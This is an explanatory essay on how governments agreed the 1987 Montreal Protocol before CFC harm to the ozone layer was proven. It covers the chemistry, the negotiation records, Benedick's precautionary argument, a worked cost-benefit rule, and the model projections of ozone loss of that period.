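# Agreeing ozone controls before scientific proof of harm in 1987

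## What was known about ozone loss, and what was agreed in 1987

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is an international treaty that limits the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Governments adopted it in Montreal on 16 September 1987, after negotiations convened by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). Its main targets were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), long-lived industrial chemicals that release chlorine when sunlight breaks them up at high altitude. Industrial countries that joined had to cut their CFC consumption to half its 1986 level by the end of the 1990s.

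When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, nobody had firmly shown that CFCs had thinned the ozone layer worldwide. Richard Benedick, the diplomat who led the American delegation, made this central to his account of the treaty. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, his testimony to a US Senate committee, Benedick (2005) called the treaty "preventive action on a global scale". Other observers give more weight to the shock of the Antarctic ozone hole, the authority of scientific assessment, or national and commercial interests. Much of the disagreement is about how much of the scientific case had been established by mid-1987.

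### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of the usual two. *The Changing Ozone Layer* (Bojkov, 1995), a booklet for the World Meteorological Organization and UNEP, gives its concentration as three molecules in every ten million molecules of air, enough to form a layer about 3 mm thick if all of it were gathered at ground level. About 90 per cent of ozone is in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 km up, where it absorbs harmful ultraviolet radiation from the sun. Part of that radiation, known as UV-B, can damage DNA and cause cancer. Scientists monitor column ozone, the total amount above a given point on the ground, because a thinner column lets more UV-B through.

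Sunlight both makes ozone and helps destroy it. Ultraviolet light splits an ordinary oxygen molecule into two atoms, and each atom can join another oxygen molecule to form ozone. Natural compounds of nitrogen, hydrogen and chlorine constantly break ozone down, and CFCs add to this loss. The amount of ozone in the stratosphere depends on the balance between production and loss.

Chemists first made CFCs in 1928. They do not burn, are not poisonous and hardly react with anything, which suited them to spray cans, foams, refrigerators and the cleaning of electronic parts. Their inertness also makes them dangerous, because they survive in the lower atmosphere, where most gases react or wash out in rain, and air movements slowly carry them upwards. In *Introduction and Science Summary*, the opening chapter of a large international assessment, Watson and colleagues (1985) gave average atmospheric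 residence times of about 75 years for CFC-11 and 110 years for CFC-12, the two most widely used kinds.

Around the height where ozone is densest, some 19 to 23 km up, and above it, energetic ultraviolet light knocks chlorine atoms off the CFC molecules. Two reactions then follow:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine destroys ozone in a cycle of two reactions. In the first, a chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, forming chlorine monoxide and leaving ordinary oxygen. In the second, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom, forming ordinary oxygen and releasing the chlorine atom. The net effect is that one ozone molecule and one free oxygen atom become two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The chlorine acts as a catalyst because it comes out unchanged, and one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction binds it in a more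 stable compound. Bromine from halons, a related family of fire-extinguishing chemicals, takes part in similar cycles and destroys more ozone per kilogram than chlorine.

Scientists could not calculate from these two reactions alone how much ozone a given quantity of CFCs would remove. The chlorine cycle interacts with the nitrogen and hydrogen cycles, and other gases that were increasing, such as methane and nitrous oxide, alter all three. UNEP's *Executive Summary of the Assessment of Ozone Layer Modification* (1986), which went to the negotiators that December, warned that the effect of any single gas "cannot be considered in isolation". Scientists therefore had to rely on computer models to estimate future ozone loss.

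### Five steps of proof

To make a complete case against CFCs, scientists had to show that the mechanism worked, find the chlorine in the stratosphere, measure a loss of ozone, attribute that loss to CFCs, and show that the extra ultraviolet light had harmed people or other living things. By mid-1987 they had done the first two. The other three were still unresolved, to different degrees.

The mechanism had been proposed thirteen years earlier and had held up well. About 150 scientists from eleven countries contributed to the assessment that Watson and colleagues introduced, and they reported no significant new catalytic cycle since the previous assessment in 1982. They had revised the measured speed of several reactions, including the second of the two above. These revisions raised or lowered the predicted ozone loss but did not cast doubt on the cycle. Laboratory experiments had established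 the individual reactions but could not reproduce the atmosphere's mixture of chemistry and weather, so scientists had to use models to estimate the reactions' combined effect.

The evidence for the second step was also strong. Watson and colleagues reported that by late 1985 the air held about 230 parts per trillion of CFC-11 and 400 of CFC-12, both growing by about 5 per cent a year. The rise in CFC-11 matched the releases that manufacturers reported. The rise in CFC-12 was larger than their figures could explain, and nobody had good data on Soviet and East European releases. According to UNEP's summary, scientists had by then observed most of the key constituents of the stratosphere, generally at the concentrations that the models simulated, although observations and models disagreed for some important ones.

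The evidence for ozone loss varied by region and altitude. Statistical analyses had found no significant trend in total ozone, but a small decline is hard to detect because total ozone varies with the season and the weather, and the eleven-year solar cycle alone moves the global figure by 1 to 2 per cent. Measurements at a network of stations indicated that ozone in the middle and upper stratosphere fell by 2 to 3 per cent during the 1970s, although this estimate depended on a correction for fine particles in the air. The loss over Antarctica was much larger, but seasonal. October values there had fallen by about 40 per cent since 1957, mostly since the mid-1970s.

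UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1986) records Norway's delegate saying that there was scientific evidence of general ozone depletion, and UNEP's deputy director referring to reported losses over northern Europe. In June 1987 a NASA scientist announced satellite findings of a loss of about 4 per cent over seven years. Other scientists had yet to confirm the result, and the Ozone Trends Panel, which began work that year to settle such questions, did not report until March 1988. It seems that by the summer of 1987 scientists suspected global depletion but had no agreed measurement of it.

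Evidence about the cause was weaker still, since there was no accepted global loss to explain. The small decline in the upper stratosphere agreed qualitatively with model calculations, which was some evidence that CFCs were responsible but well short of proof. The cause of the Antarctic loss had not been established. *Antarctic Ozone Changes*, a chapter in a later scientific assessment, notes that none of the photochemical models had predicted a change of that size. Researchers were still weighing chemical explanations against meteorological ones. UNEP's summary concluded cautiously that the implications for ozone elsewhere were unknown.

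Scientists had good physical reasons to expect that a thinner ozone column would let through more UV-B, and reasons to expect that more UV-B would cause more skin cancer. Nobody had observed either increase as a result of CFCs. The committee behind the 1986 summary had not discussed the relation between column ozone and ground-level UV-B at that session, and left it to a separate assessment of effects later that year.

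### The ultraviolet measurements

Benedick adds that there was no evidence of increased UV-B at the earth's surface, and that the measurements that existed showed a decrease. This was awkward for his own side in the negotiations.

The best-known record came from the United States and was published more fully five months after the signing. *Biologically effective ultraviolet radiation* (1988), published in *Science*, analyzed readings from a network of ground stations between 1974 and 1985. It reported no increase in this radiation over the period, a somewhat milder finding than the decrease Benedick describes. *The Nation* (1988), in the *Los Angeles Times*, gave the number of stations as eight and reported one researcher's warning that the good news might be temporary or reflect only a short-term trend.

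These readings were weak evidence about the ozone layer because the amount of ultraviolet light reaching a meter on the ground depends on more than the ozone overhead. *Solar Ultraviolet Radiation at the Earth's Surface* (1989) lists the height of the sun and the abundance of natural and man-made substances that scatter or absorb the light. Cloud, haze and polluted air can therefore hide a change higher up. Ozone near the ground absorbs ultraviolet light too, and by Bojkov's account, its local concentrations over the northern middle latitudes had more than doubled in a century. The *Science* paper treated the absence of an increase as a sign that the lower atmosphere was blocking more UV-B than people had supposed. The readings also came from only eight stations in one country, so they could not represent the globe or show what was happening in Antarctica.

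A further reason, probably the most important, is that the theory did not yet predict an increase in ultraviolet. Total ozone showed no significant trend in the period covered by the 1986 summary, and models that included the changes in all the trace gases predicted none. A flat or slightly falling ultraviolet record was thus compatible with the theory and could not refute its forecast of future harm. But anyone who wanted to see injury before paying for controls could point out that the instruments showed none.

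### From the hypothesis to the treaty

The science and the diplomacy overlapped, and the order of events matters to the later argument about them.

- 1974: Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, proposed that CFCs carry chlorine into the stratosphere. A year earlier Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, at the University of Michigan, had theorised that chlorine there would destroy ozone.
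- 22 March 1985: Governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, a framework for research and cooperation. They had failed to agree on control measures to go with it.
- May 1985: British scientists reported that early-spring ozone over Halley Bay in Antarctica was about 40 per cent lower than in the 1960s. This was the Antarctic ozone hole.
- 1–5 December 1986: The Vienna Group, the UNEP working group that drafted the protocol, held its first session in Geneva. The United States proposed a freeze and then phased reductions of as much as 95 per cent. The European Economic Community suggested, as an interim stage, a limit on production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 alone.
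- 23–27 February 1987: The group met again in Vienna. UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) on that session shows the Community accepting that some reduction in production could be a desirable precaution, if industry had time to adjust.
- 27–30 April 1987: At the third session, in Geneva, the experts agreed in principle on a freeze in 1990 and a 20 per cent cut by 1992, as Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported. American experts said that this did not go far enough.
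- 16 September 1987: The conference in Montreal adopted the protocol, and delegates signed it.
- About two weeks later: Scientists announced the first results of the 1987 Antarctic expedition, which had been in the field while the negotiators settled the last compromises. They had found high levels of chlorine in the stratosphere and the worst seasonal loss of ozone so far.

### What the governments agreed

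UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) covered eight chemicals in two groups: CFCs 11, 12, 113, 114 and 115, and halons 1211, 1301 and 2402. The limits applied to each country's total for each group, with each chemical weighted by its estimated power to destroy ozone, so a tonne of CFC-113 counted as 0.8 tonnes of CFC-11. The treaty entered into force on 1 January 1989, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), and the start of the freezes was set from that date. Annual CFC consumption (production plus imports minus exports) could not exceed its 1986 level from 1 July 1989, 80 per cent of that level from 1 July 1993, and 50 per cent from 1 July 1998. Production had similar ceilings but could exceed them by 10 per cent of the 1986 level, rising to 15 per cent at the last stage,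 mainly so that producers could supply developing countries. Halons faced only a freeze at 1986 levels, from 1 January 1992. Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kg per person a year could delay each measure by ten years. Expert reviews would begin in 1990 and recur at least every four years. Based on these reviews, the parties could tighten the controls, or cancel the final CFC cut by a two-thirds majority that also represented two-thirds of the parties' consumption.

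The preamble calls the controls "precautionary measures", but it also makes the eventual elimination of the chemicals depend on developments in scientific knowledge. Negotiators had also combined precaution with appeals to science. In April, according to UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) on the third session, West Germany's delegate conceded that science had not established a strict causal link between CFC emissions and effects on human health, and argued that such a link would probably emerge only when it was too late for efficient countermeasures. He also claimed that there was "sufficient proof of CFC involvement in ozone layer modification" to justify severe restrictions worldwide. One government could thus believe both that it was acting before harm to health had been proved and that it had enough proof of CFCs' effect on ozone to act.

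## Benedick's case that governments led before the proof

Benedick's account of the treaty centers on governments' decision to act before scientists had proof of harm. He made the case at length in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991, enlarged in 1998) and was still returning to it in 2011. Earlier environmental agreements, he argues, responded to harm that had already happened, while at Montreal governments accepted immediate costs to prevent harm that was only forecast. He thinks they were right, because waiting for proof would have been more dangerous than acting without it.

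### Present costs and future dangers

The costs of controls were easy to see because manufacturers used CFCs in thousands of products, and outside spray cans almost none of these uses had a ready replacement. In *Contrasting Approaches*, a paper comparing the ozone and climate negotiations, Benedick (1999) recalls industry's warning that restrictions would endanger nearly $400 billion of capital investment and hundreds of thousands of jobs. That figure is the investment at stake, not the cost of controls, and it came from the companies that would have to pay. But ministers had no better evidence that the change would be cheap.

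The benefits of controls were remote. Benedick told the senators that the models predicted no global depletion for at least twenty years if emissions stayed at their existing level. A minister who agreed to controls in 1987 would probably be out of office long before anyone could tell whether they had been necessary.

Benedick sometimes understates what scientists knew. In the 1999 paper he writes that throughout the negotiations there was "absolutely no scientific evidence" of ozone depletion caused by CFCs, but scientists had measured a small decline in the upper stratosphere that roughly agreed with the models. In his Senate testimony he says, more exactly, that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss over the middle latitudes. This more modest claim is enough for his argument, because a government that insisted on a measured global loss, traced to CFCs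 and already injuring people, would still have had to wait.

He then argues that waiting is unsafe because serious damage may come without early warning. Benedick (2011), in *Considerations on Governance for Climate Remediation Technologies*, puts the natural concentration of chlorine in the upper atmosphere at about 0.6 parts per billion. As CFC use spread, the concentration doubled and then tripled with no apparent effect on ozone. Once it passed about two parts per billion, according to his testimony, springtime ozone over Antarctica collapsed.

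People were also slow to believe the warning. Benedick reports that the British scientists who found the Antarctic loss at first hesitated to publish because the numbers seemed too fantastic. American and Japanese satellites had passed over the same region, but he says their operators had programmed the computers to reject readings so far below what the models allowed.

Some of this is hindsight, because the negotiators did not know of a threshold at two parts per billion, and scientists worked out the chemistry behind it only later. The world did receive one timely warning, thirteen years before the treaty, when Molina and Rowland published their hypothesis. They based it on chemical reasoning, not on any change in the ozone layer, so a government that accepted only measured damage as evidence would have had to disregard it. On balance, this helps Benedick's case.

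Finally, Benedick argues that the damage might be irreversible by the time it was proved. In *Environmental Decision Making and Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, Benedick (2001) estimates that the Antarctic ozone hole will take about 75 years to overcome, even with the chemicals phased out. That is most of a human lifetime, which is less than "irreversible" suggests, but still long enough that a government that regretted waiting could do little about it.

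These claims depend on one another. If ozone loss were certain to begin gradually and visibly, governments could safely wait for the first signs. If CFCs disappeared from the air within weeks, they could wait for full proof and then stop the harm almost at once. Governments could count on neither, so it made sense to pay for controls early.

### How to lead without proof

The most general practical lesson Benedick drew from the negotiations is that political leaders should weigh the risks of delay against the costs of action and should not treat uncertainty as a reason to do nothing. He credits President Reagan and the governments of nine smaller countries, among them Canada, Norway and Sweden, with doing this. Most governments were unwilling at the start, and he says the United States and Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who headed UNEP, had to push them.

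According to the 1999 paper, American diplomats did more than present evidence. They cultivated quiet support from Belgium, Denmark and West Germany inside the European Community, and sent teams to win over Japan and the Soviet Union. They also sent American environmental campaigners to Britain to encourage their counterparts to raise embarrassing questions in Parliament, and the British government formally protested about Benedick's part in this. Benedick ran much of the campaign, so he would probably rate its importance highly.

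Benedick puts equal weight on shared scientific assessment. The governments began with incompatible positions, and in an article adapted from a 2001 address to the American Physical Society, he calls a commonly accepted body of data and analysis the prerequisite for a political solution. The large assessment of 1985 had already brought together American agencies, the West German research ministry and the European Commission. Governments that later disagreed about controls had therefore taken part in the same study and could not easily dismiss it as a rival's propaganda.

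Besides agreeing among themselves, scientists had to work alongside the diplomats and explain what each proposed control would achieve. Benedick thought this model could be used for other problems. In the summer of 1987 he recommended that the United States propose a similar intergovernmental assessment of climate change, and governments founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change the following year. Some officials who had tried to weaken the American position on ozone liked the idea because they hoped it would give governments more control over the science. Some environmentalists feared that it would. Benedick expected most scientists to resist such pressure, and believes they did.

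Benedick's rule for speaking in public was never to exaggerate. He insisted that the American delegation present the science as it stood, ambiguities included, because opponents could have exploited a single inflated claim. Opponents inside the Reagan administration made the opposite mistake and belittled the danger, claiming among other things that people could protect themselves with cowboy hats and sunglasses. Benedick says the ridicule that followed from Congress, scientists, the press and the White House itself helped lead Reagan to reaffirm the strong American position.

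Benedick contrasts this restraint with the climate debate. He writes that some campaigners stirred up panic after the hot summer of 1988, hardened industry's resistance, and lost the public's attention when the next summers were more normal. The comparison is suggestive but weak as evidence, because the two problems differ in many other ways, including an important one that Benedick himself names. The theory was robust in both cases, but the probable consequences of ozone depletion were "strikingly clear for the negotiators": global, fatal and likely within decades. The timing, place and severity of harm from climate change were much less certain.

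That remark is in tension with his description of the ozone science as speculative, but he seems to mean two different things. Nobody had observed the predicted loss, and model estimates of it kept changing, but scientists had a fairly good idea of what a large loss would do. If so, his argument supports acting on serious dangers with a well-tested mechanism, and gives much less support to acting on any alarming conjecture.

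Benedick advises governments to give industry a firm signal. A chemical company has little reason to develop a more expensive substitute while CFCs remain cheap and legal. A scheduled cut changes this, because the company knows that the old market will shrink and that its competitors face the same limit. Benedick says the 1987 targets were beyond the best technology then available but not unrealistic. Four months after the treaty was signed, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for CFC substitutes in Washington. The telephone company AT&T, working with a small Florida firm, announced a solvent made from citrus fruit that could replace CFC-113 in cleaning circuit boards. The timing fits his account, although the main American industry coalition had already accepted international controls a year before the treaty.

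Governments could send companies a firm signal without making a final decision. According to Benedick, American negotiators recognised that existing knowledge did not justify a total ban and that other governments would not have accepted one. The treaty therefore set step-by-step cuts on fixed dates, with expert panels to reassess the science and technology at intervals. Companies could plan around the dates, and governments could revise the controls later.

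### The American legal standard of 1977

American law had stopped requiring proof ten years before the treaty. In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to let the administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate substances that might harm the ozone layer. Benedick quotes the test, which covered any substance that, in the administrator's judgment, "may reasonably be anticipated to affect the stratosphere", if that effect "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". Pielke's essay on the politics of ozone, *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, credits the language largely to Radford Byerly, a staff member of the House science committee.

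The test has two links, one from the substance to the stratosphere and one from the stratosphere to human welfare. The administrator needed a reasonable expectation of each, not proof. By 1987 the established mechanism and the chlorine found in the stratosphere went a long way towards satisfying the first, and the expected rise in UV-B and skin cancer was relevant to the second. The administrator did not have to wait for a measured loss of ozone, for its attribution to CFCs, or for anyone to fall ill, but the word "reasonably" still ruled out guesswork. The passage settled when an official could act, but not how deep the cuts should go.

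American officials had argued this for some years. Morris gives several examples in *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle*, a history written for an advocacy institute. Russell Peterson chaired the federal Council on Environmental Quality after 26 years as a chemist at DuPont. Arguing in 1976 for a ban on CFCs in spray cans, he said that chemicals "are not innocent until proven guilty". Alexander Schmidt, head of the Food and Drug Administration, weighed the "negligible benefit" of such products against a "possible catastrophic risk".

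Schmidt's comparison was easy because hairspray and deodorant did not need CFCs. The benefits of CFCs in refrigeration, insulation and electronics were not negligible, so the argument that had worked against spray cans could not by itself justify the treaty. For those uses, the cost of delay mattered more. Alan Miller, an environmental lawyer, made this point to a Senate committee in 1981, warning that waiting ten years would be expensive. Morris, whom Miller advised on the history, adds that a petition Miller drafted forced the EPA to adopt its plan for protecting the ozone layer. The low legal threshold therefore affected policy inside the United States, though it bound no other government.

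### What delegates argued in 1987

UNEP's reports of the negotiations show that delegates argued for precaution, and that several of them used the word, months before anyone signed the treaty. So although Benedick wrote his accounts after the treaty had succeeded, he was not reading that philosophy into earlier events.

According to UNEP, the American delegate at the Vienna session in February 1987 pointed out that another quarter of a million tons of CFCs had entered the atmosphere since the group last met. He warned against counting on methane to offset the damage, because future methane emissions were uncertain and methane stays in the air for a much shorter time than CFCs. He compared the protocol to building a bridge, where nobody has to prove that the bridge will collapse before building in safeguards. He concluded that if governments had to err, they should "err on the side of caution".

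The analogy works well against a demand for certainty, because the demand looks odd in a case where everyone accepts safety margins. It helps less in deciding how much to spend, because engineers know from experience how bridges fail and what an extra margin costs, whereas the negotiators had no other ozone layer to learn from. The speech also gives Benedick no independent support, since he led the American delegation. He used almost the same phrase about erring towards caution in his 2011 essay, where he applied it to technologies for cooling the climate.

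The European Commission's delegate is a better witness, because the Community was resisting deep cuts. At the same session he accepted that "some reduction in production could be a desirable precautionary measure", because the first full review of the controls would take a long time. Even in April the Community would commit only to a freeze followed by an automatic 20 per cent cut, with anything deeper depending on later reviews. The Commission argued that a stricter treaty would be pointless if large producers and consumers refused to sign it.

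West Germany's delegate made the strongest case in April. According to UNEP's report, he argued against waiting for proof of harm to health because of the "large time constants involved". CFCs take years to rise into the stratosphere and then release chlorine for decades. By the time doctors could detect an increase in disease, the chemicals that would cause the next decades of disease would already be in the air. Proof of injury would therefore be the same harm that the policy is meant to prevent, and a government that insists on it has in effect decided to let the harm begin. The argument carries extra weight because it came from a member of the reluctant Community.

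Tolba told the same meeting that he had feared governments would use scientific disagreement as an excuse for doing nothing. He thought they had lost that excuse once modellers meeting at Würzburg reached similar results. He proposed acting on what was known while researching what was not. His plan was a freeze in 1990, then a further cut of 20 per cent every two years, reaching zero in 2000. Scientists would review every four years whether further reductions were needed. Sweden's delegate supported him and wanted the treaty to make clear to producers that they should look for alternatives. This is essentially Benedick's lesson about signals.

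Other delegates drew more cautious conclusions from the same uncertainty. Japan's delegate wanted the controls to take account of doubts about the depletion process, the economic effects and the supply of substitutes. The Soviet delegate asked for a scientifically based list of chemicals and was content to start with modest controls. Both accepted the need for controls. The word "precaution" could therefore describe both the Community's proposed cut of 20 per cent and the American proposal to cut by as much as 95 per cent. It helped governments agree to act before the proof was complete, but they could not use it to decide how large the cuts should be.

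Precaution influenced the voting rules. The draft from the April session contained two versions of a disputed further cut of 30 per cent. Under one, the cut would happen only if a majority of the parties voted for it. Under the other, it would happen unless two-thirds voted against it. Governments adopted the second approach for the last CFC cut in the final treaty, so the cut would go ahead even if the evidence remained unclear, unless its opponents persuaded enough other parties to vote against it.

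### When it is worth acting before proof

Benedick describes the decision at Montreal as "a balancing of probabilities" in which the risks of waiting for fuller evidence finally seemed too great. This implies that governments should act now if the expected harm added by waiting exceeds what waiting would save.

To make the rule precise, suppose that governments can either adopt controls now or wait a fixed time for decisive evidence. Acting now is better if:

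p × H > (1 − p) × C + p × D

Here p is the probability that the danger is real, and H is the extra harm that waiting causes if it is. C is what waiting saves if the danger is not real and the controls are never needed. D is what waiting saves if the danger is real and governments have to adopt the controls later. D is positive if substitutes become cheaper in the meantime, and negative if a hurried changeover costs more than a gradual one.

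The chemicals' lifetimes help to determine H. If a gas has an average lifetime of L years, the fraction of a release that remains after t years is exp(−t/L). With lifetimes of 65 years for CFC-11 and 130 years for CFC-12, about 46 per cent of the CFC-11 and 68 per cent of the CFC-12 would remain after 50 years. The 1985 assessment's averages, about 75 and 110 years, give 51 and 63 per cent, so the choice of estimate changes little. Less than 1 per cent of a gas with a one-year lifetime would remain after five years.

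The scientific sub-group at the April session estimated 1985 output at about 340,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and 440,000 tonnes of CFC-12. If governments had waited ten years, output had stayed at that level, and all of it had escaped as soon as it was made, about 1.5 million tonnes of the CFC-11 and 2.9 million tonnes of the CFC-12 would still have been in the air fifty years after the wait ended, given lifetimes of 65 and 130 years. No later decision could have removed them. This estimate is crude, because much of the CFC in refrigerators and foams escapes only after years, and output might have grown or fallen.

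Long lifetimes also help explain why waiting is tempting. Each year's emissions add only a little to the stock already in the air, so one more year of study looks harmless. The same reasoning applies the next year, and the stock keeps growing.

This example of the rule uses invented figures, in units that could be billions of dollars. There is a 30 per cent chance that the danger is real, and if it is, waiting ten years adds 100 units of harm. The controls cost 20 units. Waiting saves all 20 if the danger is false, but only 5 if it is real. The expected harm from waiting is then 0.3 × 100, or 30 units. The expected saving is 0.7 × 20 plus 0.3 × 5, or 15.5 units, so governments should act. Each later row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

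| Assumption changed | Expected harm added by waiting | Expected saving from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 15.5 | Act |
| Probability of danger is 10 per cent, not 30 | 10 | 18.5 | Wait |
| Added harm is 40 units, not 100 | 12 | 15.5 | Wait |
| Unneeded controls would waste 50 units, not 20 | 30 | 36.5 | Wait |
| Harm comes in 50 years, discounted at 3 per cent a year | 6.8 | 15.5 | Wait |
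| Early cancellation limits the waste to 10 units, not 20 | 30 | 8.5 | Act |

With the original costs and harm, acting becomes the better choice once the probability of harm exceeds about 17 per cent. Governments can therefore have good reason to act against a danger that they think will probably not materialise, which is the main strength of Benedick's position. But serious harm and incomplete proof do not settle the matter, because waiting is better if the danger is unlikely enough or the controls are costly enough.

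The length of the wait also matters, especially if most of the cost is a single, unrecoverable payment for new plant. Suppose that decisive evidence would arrive in two years instead of ten, and that the shorter wait would add only 20 units of harm. The expected harm from waiting would fall to 6 units. Waiting would still save an expected 14 units, because the payment would be avoided if the danger proved false, so it would be worth waiting. When West Germany argued about time constants, it was partly denying that such evidence would come soon.

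If governments can cancel controls, they lose less by acting on a false alarm, so they can act when the probability of harm is lower. The Protocol's staged cuts and regular reviews were therefore justified by more than diplomatic convenience, although they could not recover money that companies had already spent on new equipment.

The row on discounting is the most awkward for Benedick. At 3 per cent a year, 100 units of harm fifty years away count for only about 23 today, and the case for acting disappears. It holds at 1 per cent, where they count for about 61. Benedick told the senators that the usual tools of economic analysis could be deceptive and did not properly reflect ecological costs, especially those far in the future. He has a point, since the choice of discount rate can decide the answer regardless of the atmospheric evidence. But a government that refuses to calculate still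 has to decide how much weight to give a cancer in 2040 against a cost in 1990.

Governments later struck a similar balance in Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration. Morris presents this principle as the official definition of the precautionary principle. It states that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone measures to prevent damage. It applies only where the threatened damage is serious or irreversible and the measures are cost-effective.

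The negotiators of 1987 had no agreed values for p or H and relied on model projections of future ozone loss for both. A government that trusted only the lowest projections could have followed the same rule and decided to wait.

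## The model projections that stood in for proof

In 1987 governments agreed that several computer models gave similar ozone losses when run with the same future emissions, but they did not agree on how much ozone the world would lose. Each projection estimated the percentage by which column ozone would fall by a given date if the world released a certain amount of CFCs each year and if methane, nitrous oxide and carbon dioxide changed in a certain way. A projection could be wrong because the model's chemistry was incomplete or because emissions turned out differently.

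### From emissions to column ozone

Modellers started with annual emissions of each chemical. These were already estimates, because companies knew how much they had sold but not when it would escape.

The model then had to move the gas upwards. A one-dimensional model treats the atmosphere as a single vertical column that stands for the whole globe. The version that Kinnison et al. describe had 44 layers between the ground and 56 km, and followed 37 substances through 119 chemical reactions and another 46 driven by sunlight. The amount of a substance at each height, n, changed over time according to an equation of this form:

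∂n/∂t = P − L − ∂F/∂z

P is the rate at which reactions produce the substance, L is the rate at which they remove it, and F is its upward flow at height z. The last term is the difference between what leaves the top of a layer and what enters at the bottom. The flow came from a simple rule for mixing:

F = −K × N × ∂(n/N)/∂z

N is the density of the air, so n/N is the gas's share of the air. The gas spreads from heights where this share is large to heights where it is small, and K sets the speed. K stands in for all the real winds, with one value for each height. Modellers chose these values to match measurements of other gases over the northern middle latitudes, according to Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues in *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*, the modelling chapter of the 1985 assessment.

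For a CFC near the ground, P and L are almost zero, so the gas accumulates and spreads upwards. In the stratosphere, sunlight makes L large, and each molecule that breaks up adds chlorine. The model then divided that chlorine between active forms, which attack ozone, and inactive compounds such as hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which do not. It used the active part to calculate how fast ozone disappeared in each layer and what new balance the ozone reached. The modeller added up the layers to get column ozone and compared the total with that of a reference atmosphere, usually one without CFCs or the atmosphere of about 1980.

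For the 1985 assessment, six groups, including one at DuPont, a leading CFC manufacturer, ran one-dimensional models with the same reaction rates. The models projected that column ozone would fall by about 5 to 8 per cent if CFC emissions stayed at the 1980 rate until the atmosphere stopped changing and other gases stayed constant. The projected loss at 40 km up was 60 to 80 per cent. The column lost far less because there is little ozone at that height, and because losing it lets more ultraviolet light reach the air below, where the light makes new ozone. Chlorine also ties up some of the nitrogen oxides that would otherwise destroy ozone at middle heights. A small total could therefore result from large changes that nearly cancelled out, and a modest error in any of these changes could alter the total a good deal.

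Two-dimensional models add latitude and can follow the seasons, but they still average around each circle of latitude. For the same emissions they gave a larger global loss, about 9 per cent, with roughly 4 per cent in the tropics, 9 per cent in temperate zones and 14 per cent near the poles. This is partly because air sinks at high latitudes in winter, bringing down ozone-poor air from around 40 km. A one-dimensional model cannot show this because it leaves out latitude. The difference mattered to countries far from the equator, and Norway's delegate stressed it at the Geneva session in April 1987.

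Models that used the same reaction rates still differed considerably in the ozone losses they projected. When modellers set stratospheric chlorine at 8 parts per billion and left other gases unchanged, the one-dimensional models gave losses from about 3 to 9 per cent. At 15 parts per billion, the range was 9 to 22 per cent. Much of the disagreement came from nitrogen, because ozone in these models fell steeply once chlorine exceeded the nitrogen compounds available to bind it. In DuPont's own calculations, 18 parts per billion of chlorine removed 4.5 per cent of the ozone column with nitrogen compounds at 31 parts per billion, and 45 per cent with them at 13.

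The projections also depended on other gases. Doubling methane raised column ozone by 0.3 to 2.9 per cent, depending on the model. Doubling carbon dioxide raised it by 1.2 to 3.5 per cent, mainly by cooling the stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone. Some one-dimensional models projected no ozone loss with 8 parts per billion of chlorine and increases in methane, nitrous oxide and carbon dioxide. Every model that included all these gases still projected a loss when chlorine reached 15 parts per billion.

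### Why the estimates kept moving

The US National Academy of Sciences reported on ozone depletion four times between 1976 and 1984. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) gives the academy's first estimate of the eventual loss as 7.5 per cent and its 1979 estimate as 16.5 per cent, with half of that loss expected within thirty years. The academy lowered the estimate to between 5 and 9 per cent in its 1982 report and to between 2 and 4 per cent in its 1984 report. The international assessment of 1985–86 then raised it.

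These reports did not all assume the same emissions, so the best measure of how the science changed is a series of calculations by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in California. About once a year from 1974, its modellers used the latest chemistry to calculate the eventual ozone loss if CFC-11 and CFC-12 emissions stayed at the 1974 rate for ever.

| Assessment | Projected eventual loss, per cent | Livermore result nearest in time, per cent |
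|---|---|---|
| Academy, 1976 | 7.5 | 14 (1975), 7 (1977) |
| Academy, 1979 | 16.5 | 19 (1979) |
| Academy, 1982 | 5 to 9 | 5 (1981) |
| Academy, 1984 | 2 to 4 | 4 (1984) |
| International, 1985–86 | 5 to 8 in one-dimensional models, about 9 in two-dimensional | 7 (1985) |

The Livermore figures follow the published assessments closely, so most of the change in the projections came from chemistry and not from changing views about industry. Johnston and colleagues trace it largely to hydroxyl, a highly reactive fragment of the water molecule. Hydroxyl frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride. It also turns nitrogen dioxide, which would otherwise bind some of the active chlorine, into nitric acid. Both effects increase the amount of ozone that chlorine destroys. The projected loss from CFCs therefore rose when new laboratory measurements implied more hydroxyl at a height of about 25 km, and fell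 when they implied less.

Livermore ran a second calculation for an imaginary fleet of high-flying aircraft that released nitrogen oxides. The fleet's projected effect went from a 10 per cent loss of ozone in 1974 to a 4 per cent gain in 1978 and back to a 7 per cent loss in 1981. After 1977 the two series tended to move in opposite directions, as they should if hydroxyl was responsible, since hydroxyl disables the nitrogen oxides that aircraft emit. The swings could therefore be traced to hydroxyl, but nobody had yet measured it at the heights that mattered most, so the projections could still change for the same reason.

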